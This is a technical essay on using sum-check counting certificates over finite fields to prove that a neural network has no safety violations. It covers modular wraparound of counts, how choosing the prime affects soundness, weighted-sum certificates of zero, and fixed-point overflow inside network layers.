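# What a finite-field counting certificate proves about a deployed neural network

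## The certificate, the four versions of the network, and the steps between them

Neural network verification is the field of proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, which is weak evidence for a network that steers a car or helps aircraft avoid each other. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, and returns another list, such as scores for the possible labels or actions. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. This function is very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

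A counting certificate is one possible form for the proof. A powerful computer that nobody has to trust reports how many inputs from a finite set make the network break a safety rule. A much weaker computer then checks that count in a short exchange of messages, without going through the inputs. The exchange uses whole numbers modulo a prime, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers and its users want safety on a continuous range of inputs. It takes seven separate inferences to get from a verified count of zero to the conclusion that the deployed network is safe.

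### Why "no input breaks the rule" is hard to prove

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines a safety property by a precondition $P$, which picks out the inputs of interest, and a postcondition $Q$, which describes the bad outcome. A violation is an input $x$ for which $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$ both hold, where $N$ is the network. In the paper's running example, the network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should never output anything below zero. The input (1, 0) gives −5, so the property fails. A common property for classifiers is local robustness, which *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) defines as every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x_0$ getting the same label as $x_0$.

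One input is enough to refute a property, and anyone can confirm that (1, 0) is a violation by running the network on it. Proving a property is harder because the claim covers every input. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), the proofs that verifiers produce today are trees that repeat every case split the verifier made, and each leaf carries a vector that combines linear constraints into an evident contradiction. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that for Marabou, a leading verifier, the number of splits can be exponential in the number of neurons.

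Other tools probably have this problem too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete even for simple networks. For problems of this kind, when a violation exists, there is always a short proof of it. If there were also always a short proof when none exists, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which few theorists expect. Propositional logic has the same asymmetry. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in extreme cases, proofs that a formula has no solution run to hundreds of tebibytes.

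Interactive proofs avoid the obstacle by relaxing the definition of a proof, so that the checker may ask questions, choose them at random, and accept a tiny chance of error. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) outlines the method, which is to restate "there is none" as "the number of them is zero" and then check that number with the sum-check protocol. This works because a count is a sum, and a checker can probe a sum of polynomial values at random points. It works even though counting is harder than deciding. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's violations is #P-complete, where #P is the counting counterpart of NP.

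Counting requires choosing a finite set of inputs. With a spacing of 0.01, the two-input example of Marzari and colleagues has 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs, of which 8,951 are violations. They treat the discreteness as harmless because a machine can represent only finitely many numbers anyway. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead treats the input space as continuous and the "number" of violations as a share of its volume. A counting certificate needs a discrete input space, which is a grid of $2^m$ inputs, each written with $m$ bits.

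### Arithmetic modulo a prime, and logic as polynomials

Arithmetic modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6. After every operation, we divide by 7 and keep the remainder, so 5 + 4 = 2, 3 × 5 = 1, and −1 = 6. Because 7 is prime, we can also divide by any nonzero number (dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5). These numbers therefore form a finite field, written $\mathbb{F}_7$, or $\mathbb{F}_p$ for a general prime $p$. Everything below relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ in one variable over a field has at most $d$ roots. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ therefore agree at no more than $d$ of the $p$ points, so they differ at a random point with probability at least $1 - d/p$.

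Arithmetization rewrites logic as polynomials over such a field, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The usual rules appear in Katz, in *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*, a set of lecture slides:

- NOT $a$ becomes $1 - a$
- $a$ AND $b$ becomes $ab$
- $a$ OR $b$ becomes $a + b - ab$, which is the same as $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$

A toy network with a single ReLU, $N(x) = \max(0, 2x - 1)$, takes inputs from 0 up to but not including 1, and the rule is that its output must not exceed 1/4. With $m = 2$ bits, the grid points are $x = b_1/2 + b_2/4$, which gives 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The outputs at these points are 0, 0, 0 and 1/2. Only $x = 3/4$, where both bits are 1, breaks the rule. The violation indicator, which is the polynomial that equals 1 on violating grid inputs and 0 on the others, is therefore $V = b_1 b_2$. Its sum over the four bit assignments is 1.

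An encoder has to assemble the indicator of a serious network from every multiplication, addition and comparison in it, and the degree tends to grow very quickly in the process. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023) that the polynomial of a logical circuit can have a degree exponential in the circuit's height. They replace $x^2$ by $x$ after every operation, which keeps the degree at 2 or less without changing the polynomial's values at 0 and 1. Rounding and comparison are not low-degree polynomials in the numbers themselves, so an encoding usually adds variables that hold intermediate results. The list of these extra values for a given input is called the input's trace.

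### The sum-check protocol

The powerful, untrusted prover and the weak, careful verifier both know a polynomial $V$ in $n$ variables, with degree at most $d$ in each. The prover claims that the sum of $V$ over all 0/1 assignments is $c$ modulo $p$. *SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes the exchange as follows.

1. The prover sums over every variable except the first and sends the result, $g_1(X) = \sum_{x_2,\dots,x_n} V(X, x_2, \dots, x_n)$. This is a polynomial in one variable, so $d + 1$ coefficients describe it.
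2. The verifier checks that the degree is at most $d$ and that $g_1(0) + g_1(1) = c$. Then it draws a random field element $r_1$ and sends it over.
3. The claim is now that $V(r_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$, summed over the remaining variables, equals $g_1(r_1)$. That is the original problem with one variable fewer, and the two parties repeat the steps until none is left.
4. The verifier computes $V(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ for itself and accepts only if the value equals $g_n(r_n)$.

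For the toy indicator $V = x_1 x_2$ modulo 7, the true sum is 1. An honest prover sends $g_1(X) = X$, which passes because 0 + 1 = 1. A prover that falsely claims zero violations needs a polynomial of degree at most 1 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, such as $1 + 5X$, since 1 + 6 = 7 = 0. If the verifier draws $r_1 = 2$, the prover must then show that the remaining sum is 1 + 10 = 11 = 4, although the true value is $0 + 2 = 2$. In round two the prover sends $4X$, which passes because 0 + 4 = 4. The verifier then draws $r_2 = 3$ and rejects, because the prover's polynomial gives 12 = 5 and $V$ gives $2 \times 3 = 6$.

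The false claim could have passed by chance. The polynomials $1 + 5X$ and $X$ agree at $r_1 = 5$, so after that draw the prover could have answered honestly for the rest of the protocol. After $r_1 = 2$, drawing $r_2 = 0$ would have had the same effect. A prover using this strategy succeeds with probability 1/7 + (6/7)(1/7) = 13/49.

The same argument works in general. The verifier accepts a false sum only if, in some round, the prover sends a wrong polynomial and the random draw lands on one of the at most $d$ points where it agrees with the right one. Over $n$ rounds, the probability of this is at most $nd/p$. In the toy case that is 2/7, or 14/49. Levrat, Medevielle and Nardi (2025), in *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol*, give the slightly sharper bound $1 - (1 - d/p)^n$, which is exactly 13/49 in the toy case. The difference is negligible for realistic primes. With $p = 2^{61} -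 1$, a thousand variables and degree 2, both bounds are below $10^{-15}$.

In a worked example in MIT's notes, a dishonest prover passes every round check, and only the comparison in the last step exposes it. So the verifier has to evaluate $V$ itself, at a point whose coordinates are not bits and which corresponds to no input of the network. It also needs the right $V$. If the polynomial encodes the wrong property or a slightly different network, the protocol will certify its sum just as reliably.

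The best assurance available for the protocol has the same limit. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, proved its soundness in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, with an error of at most $n$ times the total degree divided by the field size. They had good reason to do so, and list several published proof systems with faulty security analyses or deployments, one of which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash. Their theorem starts from a polynomial and a claimed sum. It doesn't cover how anyone arrived at the polynomial or the code of any particular verifier.

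### The counting certificate

Fix a prime $p$, a grid of $2^m$ inputs and a violation indicator $V$ over $\mathbb{F}_p$ with degree at most $d$ in each variable. A counting certificate for the number $c$ is an accepted run of sum-check for the claim

$$\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^m} V(x) \equiv c \pmod p.$$

If the encoding uses a trace of $t$ further bits, the sum runs over pairs of an input and a trace, and the number of variables in the error bound is $n = m + t$ instead of $m$. Strictly, the guarantee is only that a verifier with random challenges would have accepted a false claim with probability at most $nd/p$.

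A live exchange convinces only the verifier who drew the random numbers, so it does not produce a certificate in the sense of a file that one can store and recheck. The standard fix is the Fiat–Shamir transform, which computes each challenge by applying a cryptographic hash function to the messages so far, so that the prover can run alone and publish the transcript. A dishonest prover can then retry in private until it gets challenges that let it pass. For a protocol with $r$ rounds and error $\epsilon$, Levrat and colleagues cite a bound of $(Q+1)^r \cdot \epsilon$ on the dishonest prover's chance of success after $Q$ hash evaluations, which would be useless with hundreds of rounds. Sum-check, however, has a stronger property called round-by-round soundness, and they add that this loss does not arise for protocols with that property.

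The verifier does little work, but the honest prover has to compute sums over the whole grid. Katz gives the prover's running time as the product of $2^n$, the time needed to evaluate the polynomial, and the sum of the degrees. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark network for aircraft collision avoidance, has five inputs. At 16 bits each, the grid has $2^{80}$ points, and a prover that handled ten million points a second would need almost four billion years. Czerner and colleagues estimate that, at the same speed, a prover that goes through every assignment of a logical formula can handle only about 33 variables in 20 minutes.

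A prover can avoid the enumeration when the problem has structure it can exploit, and the existing implementations rely on such structure. The closest to a working counting certificate is blic, a tool by Couillard and colleagues. It certifies the number of solutions of a logical circuit using a close relative of sum-check, over the field with $p = 2^{61} - 1$ elements. Its prover works on binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of a truth table that can be small even when the table is extremely large. On 172 unsatisfiable quantified formulas from a 2022 solver competition, blic solved 96 within ten minutes, while the best competing solver solved 98. Certification took about 2.8 times as long as building the diagrams. Blic's advantage is faster checking. In the largest instance of a domino-placing game, checking took about one second, while the checker for a conventional proof took well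 over an hour, partly because that checker is written in Python.

Two later tools certify that a formula has no solution, without counting. The tool icdp, from Czerner and colleagues, follows a resolution procedure from the 1960s. It handled 79 of 108 hard combinatorial formulas within 20 minutes each, and its verifier never needed more than 0.2 milliseconds, but a modern solver finds the answers about five orders of magnitude faster. ResCertify, which Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) present in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations*, handles arbitrary resolution proofs and formulas with up to 250 variables, but needs roughly 150 times as much computation as the solver picosat. It also requires a second prover that must not communicate with the first. No verifier can check that the provers don't communicate, so Czerner, Krauss and colleagues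 consider such protocols suitable for guarding against mistakes but not against attackers.

None of these tools' published tests involves a neural network. The ResCertify paper, from November 2026, names the other two protocols as the only earlier ones specific to automated reasoning that its authors know of. In theoretical work, Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026), in *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck*, use sum-check to show that a graph has no colouring with $k$ colours. This is also a proof that nothing of a certain kind exists, but it doesn't involve neural networks. The exact counter of Marzari and colleagues counts a neural network's violations but issues no certificate, so its user has to trust the verifier that it calls at every step. The counting certificate for a neural network thus combines well-understood parts that nobody seems to have put together and run.

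### Four versions of the network

People say "the network" for at least four different objects. A single multiplication, 0.3 × 0.7, is enough to show how they differ.

The real-valued network is the mathematical function on real numbers, without rounding. In this version the product is 0.21. Safety properties that cover a continuous region, such as local robustness, are normally statements about this network.

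The fixed-point network replaces every value with an integer that stands for a multiple of $2^{-s}$. Zhong and colleagues use similar scaled integers because most proof systems cannot handle real numbers. With $s = 8$, the number 0.3 becomes 77 (for 77/256) and 0.7 becomes 179. Their product, 13,783, stands for a multiple of $2^{-16}$, so the network divides by 256 and drops the fraction, which leaves 53 (for 53/256, or about 0.207). The network rounds this way after each layer.

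The field computation does the same arithmetic on integers modulo $p$. If $p is large enough, the product is still 13,783. Dropping a fraction is not a field operation, so the encoding puts the quotient 53 and the remainder 215 into the trace and checks that 13,783 = 256 × 53 + 215. This check guarantees the correct quotient only if the remainder is between 0 and 255. The sum-check verifier works only with this field version of the network.

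The deployed program is the code that runs on hardware, usually in floating-point arithmetic. In the common 32-bit format, its product agrees with 0.21 to about seven significant digits. At least in this example, the program is closer to the real-valued network than the fixed-point network is, but it equals neither.

### From "the verifier accepted" to "the program is safe"

Suppose the rule for the toy network allows outputs up to 1/2 instead of 1/4. No grid input violates it, and the verifier rightly accepts a count of zero. Yet $x = 0.9$ gives 0.8. Nothing went wrong in the protocol, and running it again with fresh random numbers would not help, because repetition reduces only the probability $nd/p$ that the certified remainder is false. Every other link between the certificate and the program needs its own argument. In order, the inferences are these:

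1. The verifier accepted, so the sum of the violation indicator really does leave the stated remainder, 0, modulo $p$.
2. The remainder is 0, so the sum itself is 0, and not $p$ or some other multiple of $p$.
3. The field computation gives the same results as the fixed-point network, so the indicator is 1 exactly where the fixed-point network violates the property.
4. Every grid input has a valid trace and so enters the sum, which means that a sum of 0 leaves no violating grid input out.
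5. The fixed-point network's outputs are close enough to those of the real-valued network that the real-valued network is also safe at every grid input.
6. The real-valued network changes little enough between neighbouring grid inputs that safety on the grid extends to the whole region.
7. The deployed program's outputs are close enough to those of the real-valued network that the program is safe on the region too.

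## When a count of zero in the field means that no input violates the property

An accepted run of sum-check establishes an equation between elements of a finite field. Even in the machine-checked theorem of Garvía Bosshard and colleagues, the claimed sum is a field element, so the theorem determines the number of violations only modulo $p$. A certificate for zero is therefore consistent with a count of $p$, $2p$, or any other multiple of $p$ no larger than the number of grid points.

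The count in the field can be zero even when most inputs violate the property. For example, a very small network takes a whole number $x$ from 0 to 15, written with four bits, and outputs $12.5 - x$. The property forbids positive outputs. Every $x$ from 0 to 12 violates it, so the number of violations is 13 out of 16 inputs, which is 0 modulo 13.

Nothing inside the network has to overflow for this to happen. With $x = 8b_3 + 4b_2 + 2b_1 + b_0$, the safe inputs 13, 14 and 15 are the ones where $b_3 = b_2 = 1$ and at least one of $b_1$ and $b_0$ is 1. The violation indicator is therefore

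$$V = 1 - b_3 b_2 (b_1 + b_0 - b_1 b_0),$$

which is 0 or 1 at every grid input. In the first round, the honest prover sums over $b_2$, $b_1$ and $b_0$ and sends $g_1(X) = 8 - 3X$. The values at 0 and 1 are 8 and 5. They add up to 13, which is 0 modulo 13, so the check passes, and so does every later check, whatever numbers the verifier draws. The prover has not cheated anywhere, because the sum really is 0 in this field.

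### Two conditions that make the remainder equal the count

Modulo 17, the same sum leaves 13, the true count. Two conditions together guarantee this for any network and property:

1. On every grid input, $V$ is 1 if the input violates the property and 0 if it does not.
2. The prime $p$ is larger than $2^m$, the number of grid inputs.

Let $K$ be the number of violating grid inputs. The sum has $K$ terms equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so it equals $K$ modulo $p$. Since $0 \le K \le 2^m < p$, dividing $K$ by $p$ leaves a remainder of $K$. The remainder is therefore the exact number of violations, so a remainder of 0 means that no grid input violates the property.

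If $p$ is at most $2^m$, there is always some property with exactly $p$ violations on the grid, so relaxing the size condition requires knowing something about the network or the property. For example, if a precondition admits only $B$ grid inputs, then $p > B$ is enough. If the encoding uses traces, the sum counts input-trace pairs, so $p$ has to exceed the largest possible number of valid pairs, which can be larger than $2^m$ when one input has several traces.

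The 0/1 condition matters just as much, whatever the prime. Suppose a steering network must never turn the wheel more than 30 degrees either way, and an encoder records a violation to the right as 1 and a violation to the left as −1. In the field, −1 is $p - 1$, so one violation on each side contributes $1 + (p - 1) = p$, which is 0. If the network treats mirror-image inputs symmetrically, all its violations cancel, however many there are, and they would cancel over the ordinary integers too. Squaring the indicator fixes this, because 1 and −1 both square to 1, but it doubles the degree.

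Positive values other than 1 are less harmful, because they only require a larger prime. Katz (2005), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, first translates a logical formula by replacing OR with addition, so a clause with three true parts has the value 3. Such values are never negative, so they can't cancel over the integers, and a sum of zero still means that no assignment satisfies the formula. But with $n$ variables and $k$ clauses, the sum can reach $2^n \cdot 3^k$, and Katz requires a prime above that. For a circuit with a million clauses, this adds about 1.6 million bits to the prime. With the translation of OR that keeps every value at 0 or 1, a prime above $2^n$ is enough.

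The original sum-check paper, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992), already has the size condition. It shows how to certify the permanent of an $N \times N$ matrix of zeros and ones. This permanent counts the ways to pair off two groups of $N$ people when only some pairs are compatible, so it can't exceed $N!$. Lund and colleagues require a prime between $N!$ and $2N!$, which always exists, and note that the permanent modulo such a prime equals the permanent over the integers. The prover can safely choose the prime, as long as it supplies a short proof of primality, because every prime in the permitted range exceeds every possible count. Lund and colleagues credit the version for logical formulas to Babai and Fortnow and to Shamir.

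### Image-sized grids and a prime known in advance

In his slides on sum-check, Katz asks for a prime larger than $2^n$ and larger than $2^\lambda$ times the sum of the degrees. The first bound keeps the count from wrapping around, and the second keeps the protocol's error probability below $2^{-\lambda}$. For small grids the second bound is larger, so a prime chosen for the error probability also rules out wraparound. For images the first bound is far larger.

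A 784-pixel greyscale image with 8 bits per pixel has $m = 6272$ bits. With $\lambda = 128$ and degree 2 in each variable, a 142-bit prime would be enough for the error probability, but the count needs a 6,273-bit prime. Deployed proof systems often use a field of about $2^{254}$ elements that comes from the elliptic curve BN254. This field is large enough for the error probability but about 6,000 bits too small for the count, and it satisfies the size condition for at most 31 such pixels. The 80-bit grid for the aircraft network ACAS Xu fits easily in this field.

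Restricting the property to small changes of one image does not help much. If each pixel may move by one brightness level, there are still between $2^{784}$ and $3^{784}$ variants (pixels that are already fully black or white can move only one way). Only a prover that exploits structure in the network could handle grids this large. On the full image grid, even that prover would certify only the count's remainder, and roughly $2^{6018}$ different nonzero counts have remainder zero.

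If a network was trained without regard to $p$, there is no particular reason to expect its number of violations to be a multiple of $p$, although this is a heuristic and not a proof. But a builder who knows $p$ in advance can deliberately make the count a multiple of $p$. The builder can treat the first 32 pixels as the base-256 digits of a whole number $X$ below $2^{256}$ and make the network violate the property exactly when $X < p$. Comparing these pixels with the 32 base-256 digits of $p$ takes a few hundred ReLU neurons with small weights. The other 752 pixels can take any values, so the number of violations is $p \cdot 2^{6016}$.

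With the BN254 prime, about 19% of all possible images would then violate the property, and an honest prover would correctly certify a remainder of 0. Raising the threshold to $5p$, still below $2^{256}$, increases the share to about 94.5%. Random testing would expose either network at once. A more careful builder could make a violation also require ten other pixels to match a fixed pattern. The count would still be a multiple of $p$, but it would be $2^{80}$ times smaller, so finding a violation by sampling would be practically impossible.

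### Drawing the prime after the network is public

The false zero in the 16-input example occurs only with the prime 13, because the count is 13 and no other prime divides it. Larger counts can have more prime factors, but never many large ones, so the verifier can make a false zero unlikely by drawing a large prime at random once the network, the property and the grid are public.

Every 128-bit prime is at least $2^{127}$, so if $j$ different ones divide a nonzero count $K$, then $2^{127j} \le K \le 2^{6272}$, which limits $j$ to 49. There are more than $2^{120.4}$ primes of 128 bits, so the chance that a random one divides $K$ is at most about $49 / 2^{120.4}$, or roughly $2^{-115}$. The ordinary sum-check error adds to this and is about as small for primes of this size. Drawing the prime takes little computation because about one 128-bit number in 88 is prime.

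The same argument covers certificates for nonzero counts. If the prover claims $c$ violations and the true count is a different number $K$, then $K - c$ is a nonzero integer within the same size bound, so it also has at most 49 prime factors of 128 bits.

The order of events carries the whole argument. A builder who learns the prime before settling on the network is back to tuning the count, and a 128-bit prime is no harder to aim at than a 254-bit one. In a certificate without a live verifier, the prime can come from a hash of the network, property and grid. A dishonest builder can then change the network slightly and try again, but would need on the order of $2^{115}$ attempts. The encoder also has to write $V$ with integer coefficients, so that the same polynomial is 0 or 1 on the grid modulo every prime. The rules for NOT, AND and OR have this property. (A 128-bit prime must also leave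 enough room for the network's own intermediate values, which is a separate requirement.)

### One large prime or fifty small ones

A user who wants to rule out a false zero can take a prime above $2^{6272}$. No count can reach a prime that large, so the verifier may know it in advance. The drawback is slower arithmetic. On a 64-bit processor, a 6,273-bit number occupies 99 machine words, and multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes 9,801 word multiplications, compared with four for 128-bit numbers.

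Several smaller primes can also prove that $K$ is 0. If $K$ leaves remainder 0 modulo different primes $p_1, \dots, p_k$, then their product divides $K$, so $K$ is either 0 or at least as large as the product. Since $K$ is at most $2^m$, it must be 0 if the product exceeds $2^m$. More generally, by the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo all the primes determine any count below the product. In the 16-input example, adding the prime 5 to 13 would be enough, because their product is 65. A count of 13 leaves remainder 0 modulo 13 but remainder 3 modulo 5, which distinguishes it from 0.

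For the image grid, the prover needs fifty 128-bit primes. Any forty-nine primes below $2^{128}$ have a product below $2^{6272}$, while any fifty 128-bit primes have a product of at least $2^{6350}$. For each field multiplication, the fifty runs together need 200 word multiplications, compared with 9,801 for the single large prime, though faster multiplication methods would narrow the gap. The runs can also be done in parallel on separate machines. Using fifty primes doesn't multiply the sum-check error by fifty, because a false count is false modulo at least one of the primes, and the verifier accepts it only if the sum-check misses the error in that run.

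A nonzero count is zero modulo at most 49 of the roughly $2^{120}$ available primes. Checking the count modulo fifty fixed primes is therefore certain to show that it is nonzero, while checking it modulo one random prime does so with probability $1 - 2^{-115}$ and takes a fiftieth of the work. Since the protocol has a small error probability anyway, the certainty seems hardly worth the extra computation.

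### Proofs over the integers

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, by Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, points out that sum-check works over any integral domain, not only over finite fields. An integral domain is a number system, such as the integers, in which nonzero numbers never multiply to zero. Over the integers no count wraps around, so the size condition disappears, but the numbers become enormous. A product of 6,272 random 128-bit challenges has about 800,000 bits, and the verifier would have to evaluate $V$ with numbers of this size. In his notes, Katz gives two reasons for working modulo a prime: it keeps the numbers small, and a field simplifies the analysis.

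Working modulo a random prime gives most of the guarantees of integer arithmetic while using only field arithmetic. *Fully-Succinct Arguments over the Integers from First Principles* (Campanelli and Hall-Andersen, 2024) turns this into a general method for proving statements about integers. Each statement is a system of equations, and each equation sets the product of two weighted sums equal to a third. The verifier draws a random prime $q$ after the prover has committed to polynomials with integer coefficients, and the two parties run the rest of the protocol modulo $q$. If an equation is false over the integers, its two sides differ by a nonzero integer, and reducing modulo $q$ can hide the error only if $q$ divides this difference.

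"The sum of $V$ over the grid is $c$" is an equation of the same kind, so their lemma on random primes applies directly. For counts up to $2^{6272}$ and 128-bit primes, the lemma gives a failure probability of about $2^{-107}$. This is weaker than $2^{-115}$ because the lemma allows for 6,272 prime factors, one per bit of the count, although the count can have at most 49 prime factors of 128 bits.

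Much of the difficulty in their work comes from the commitment, a short message that binds the prover to a polynomial whose values it can later prove. A commitment based on a curve such as BN254 ties the polynomial to that curve's field, so the prover cannot simply open it modulo another prime. A counting certificate for a published network needs no commitment, since publication already prevents the builder from changing the weights. If the weights are to stay secret, the builder has to commit to them as integers before anyone draws the prime.

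Until recently there was no practical way to do that. *Relaxed Modular PCS from Arbitrary PCS and Applications to SNARKs for Integers* (Shirzad, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes Campanelli and Hall-Andersen's construction as mainly a feasibility result, impractical and not secure against quantum computers. Shirzad and colleagues build a weaker kind of commitment for integer polynomials from any ordinary commitment, with proofs whose length grows only logarithmically with the size of the polynomial and its coefficients. *Limber* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also starts from ordinary commitments and again draws the prime only after the prover has committed. Its implementation proves RSA arithmetic, which involves very large integers, more than 67 times faster than earlier methods that simulate the integers inside a fixed field. Such simulation is also a frequent source of mistakes.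 Of 27 critical bugs in deployed proof systems that Chen and colleagues cite, 9 involved arithmetic outside the system's own field.

### Proving zero without a count

A safety claim requires only that there are no violations, and there is a simpler way to certify that. All the false zeros above arise because nonzero terms add up to a multiple of $p$. If the verifier multiplies each term by an unpredictable weight, the terms almost never cancel.

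The slides by Katz contain the necessary mathematics. For a grid input $b$ and a point $r$ of $m$ field elements, let

$$\chi_b(r) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \bigl(b_i r_i + (1 - b_i)(1 - r_i)\bigr).$$

The verifier draws $r$ at random after the network is public, and the prover uses sum-check to show that $\sum_b V(b)\,\chi_b(r) = 0$. This sum is a polynomial in $r$ that has degree at most 1 in each variable and equals $V(b)$ at every grid input $b$. If any of these values is nonzero, the polynomial is nonzero and has total degree at most $m$, so it vanishes at a random point with probability at most $m/p$.

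In the 16-input example, the weighted sum modulo 13 is 0 for 1,884 of the 28,561 possible points $r$, about 6.6%, whereas the plain sum is 0 every time. For the image grid and the fixed BN254 prime, $m/p$ is about $2^{-241}$. With the weighted sum, the prime doesn't have to exceed $2^m$, and the indicator can take values other than 0 and 1, as long as it is nonzero in the field at every violating input. The steering network's violations of 1 and −1 would therefore show up too. The weighting adds only one degree in each variable, so the weighted sum is the better choice for a certificate of zero.

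An older method also works with a fixed prime. For formulas with quantifiers, Katz replaces the sum over a variable with an OR of its two cases, so the total stays at 0 or 1 in any field and the prime affects only the error probability. But the parties have to reduce the degree repeatedly, which for 6,272 variables would increase the number of rounds from 6,272 to almost 20 million. The indicator must also still be 0 or 1, because the OR of 2 and 2 is $1 - (1-2)(1-2) = 0$, even though neither is 0.

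Neither route certifies the number of violations. Certifying how often an image classifier fails, and not just that it never does, still requires either a random prime or a set of primes whose product exceeds the largest possible count.

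## Overflow and wraparound inside the network's arithmetic

With random weights on its terms, a certificate can prove a count of zero using a prime far smaller than the number of grid inputs. The prime must still be large enough to represent the numbers computed inside the network. If a layer produces a number that does not fit, it wraps around modulo the prime, and sum-check can't detect that the violation indicator no longer describes the deployed network.

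### Signed numbers in a finite field

To put a real number into the field, an encoder multiplies it by $2^s$, rounds it to an integer and takes the remainder modulo $p$. Remainders are never negative, so the encoding needs a convention for signs. Usually, the elements from 0 to $(p-1)/2$ stand for themselves, and a larger element $x$ stands for the negative number $x - p$.

Most practical experience with this encoding comes from systems that prove a network's output on a single input. *Bionetta* (2025), a technical report by Rarimo and Distributed Lab on one such system, multiplies 0.2 by −0.3 with $s = 5$ and $p = 9967$. The two numbers become 6 and −10, which the field represents as 6 and 9957. Their product in the field is 9907, which represents −60. Each factor was scaled by $2^5$, so the product is scaled by $2^{10}$, and the result is −60/1024, or about −0.059.

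The system in *Bionetta* moves the boundary for negative numbers from $(p-1)/2$ to $2^{b-1}$, where $b$ is the number of bits in $p$, so that a single bit gives the sign. With $p = 9967$, 8,192 elements represent zero and the positive numbers, and only 1,775 represent negative numbers. With $p = 257$, the rule would be useless because −1 would be the only negative number.

Sums and products keep their meaning as long as the true result lies within the encoding's range, which is −48 to 48 for $p = 97$ under the usual convention. Suppose a neuron has weights 7 and 6 and receives activations 5 and 4. The true sum is 35 + 24 = 59, but the field represents −38 as 59, so a ReLU outputs 0. If the network's output must not exceed 50, this input causes a violation, but the indicator is 0 and the count omits it. With weights −7 and −6, the true sum of −59 becomes 38, so the ReLU outputs 38 instead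 of 0. Errors of this kind can add false violations to the count.

Overflow during addition and multiplication doesn't change the final result if that result is in range. For example, if the first neuron has a third input that contributes −30, the total is 29, and the field also gives 29, even though the partial sum of 59 was out of range. Overflow causes errors when the network uses the size or sign of an overflowed number, as it does in a ReLU, a comparison or a rounding step.

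### How large the prime has to be

A neuron computes a dot product, which is a sum of $k$ products of a weight and an activation. If the weights are at most $W$ in size and the activations at most $A$, each product is at most $WA$ in size, so the sum lies between $-kWA$ and $kWA$. Two integers in this interval differ by at most $2kWA$. They therefore always have different remainders if

$$p > 2kWA.$$

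In the example, $k = 2$, $W = 7$ and $A = 5$, so $p$ must exceed 140, and the smallest suitable prime is 149. *Efficient Interactive Proofs for Linear Algebra* (Cormode and Hickey, 2019) gives the condition $q > M^2 n$ for multiplying matrices with entries up to $M$ over a field of $q$ elements, where $n$ is the length of each dot product. This condition lacks the factor of 2, so it is sufficient only for nonnegative entries.

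Signed 8-bit values have magnitude at most $2^7$, so a sum of $k = 1024$ products of two such values can reach $2^{10} \cdot 2^7 \cdot 2^7 = 2^{24}$. That takes about 24 bits plus a sign, which fits easily in a 31-bit field. With signed 16-bit values, whose magnitude can reach $2^{15}$, the sum can reach $2^{40}$, which does not fit.

Small fields make provers fast. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses the prime $p = 2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$, whose field elements each fit in one machine word. With this prime, a dot product of signed 8-bit values can have up to 65,024 terms without wrapping around. With signed 16-bit values, even a single product can wrap around, since $32{,}767^2$ is about 1.074 billion and half of the prime is about 1.065 billion.

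The condition $p > 2kWA$ treats every weight as if it were the largest one. In a published network the weights are known, so $p > 2A \sum_i |w_i|$ is enough. In the example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 13, and $2 \cdot 5 \cdot 13 = 130$, so the prime 131 is large enough.

Designers of low-precision hardware use the same kind of bound. According to *A2Q* (2023), a dot product of inputs $x_i$ and weights $w_i$ fits in a signed accumulator of $P$ bits (the register in which a chip adds up the products) if $\sum_i |x_i||w_i| \le 2^{P-1} - 1$. The partial sums fit too, since none can exceed the full sum of absolute values in magnitude. *A2Q+* (2024) proves a similar guarantee, stated as a limit on the sum of the absolute weights. Checking this limit takes one pass over the weights, and the guarantee then holds for every input in the permitted range.

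### How the scale grows from layer to layer

Multiplying an input with scale $2^s$ by weights with scale $2^s$ gives values with scale $2^{2s}$. A ReLU leaves the scale unchanged, so the next layer produces values with scale $2^{3s}$. After $L$ layers the scale is $2^{(L+1)s}$. With $s = 16$ and 20 layers, the scale alone takes up 336 bits.

In the 254-bit BN254 field, the scale takes up 240 bits after 14 layers, which leaves room for values up to about 6,200. After 15 layers it takes up 256 bits, more than the field holds.

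Letting the scale grow may still be a good choice for a shallow network. With seven layers and $s = 16$, the scale needs only 128 bits. Without rounding between layers, the trace needs no rounding remainders, and the result is exact for the rounded weights and inputs. A certificate that uses a 6,273-bit prime to hold the count of an image grid would also have ample room for 20 layers.

Deeper networks have to give up precision or rescale. *Bionetta* reports that an older tool, keras2circom, allows an average scaling factor of at most $10^{76/\ell}$ per weight in a network with $\ell$ layers. For 30 layers that is about 340, or a little over 8 bits, which *Bionetta* describes as a drastic loss of precision.

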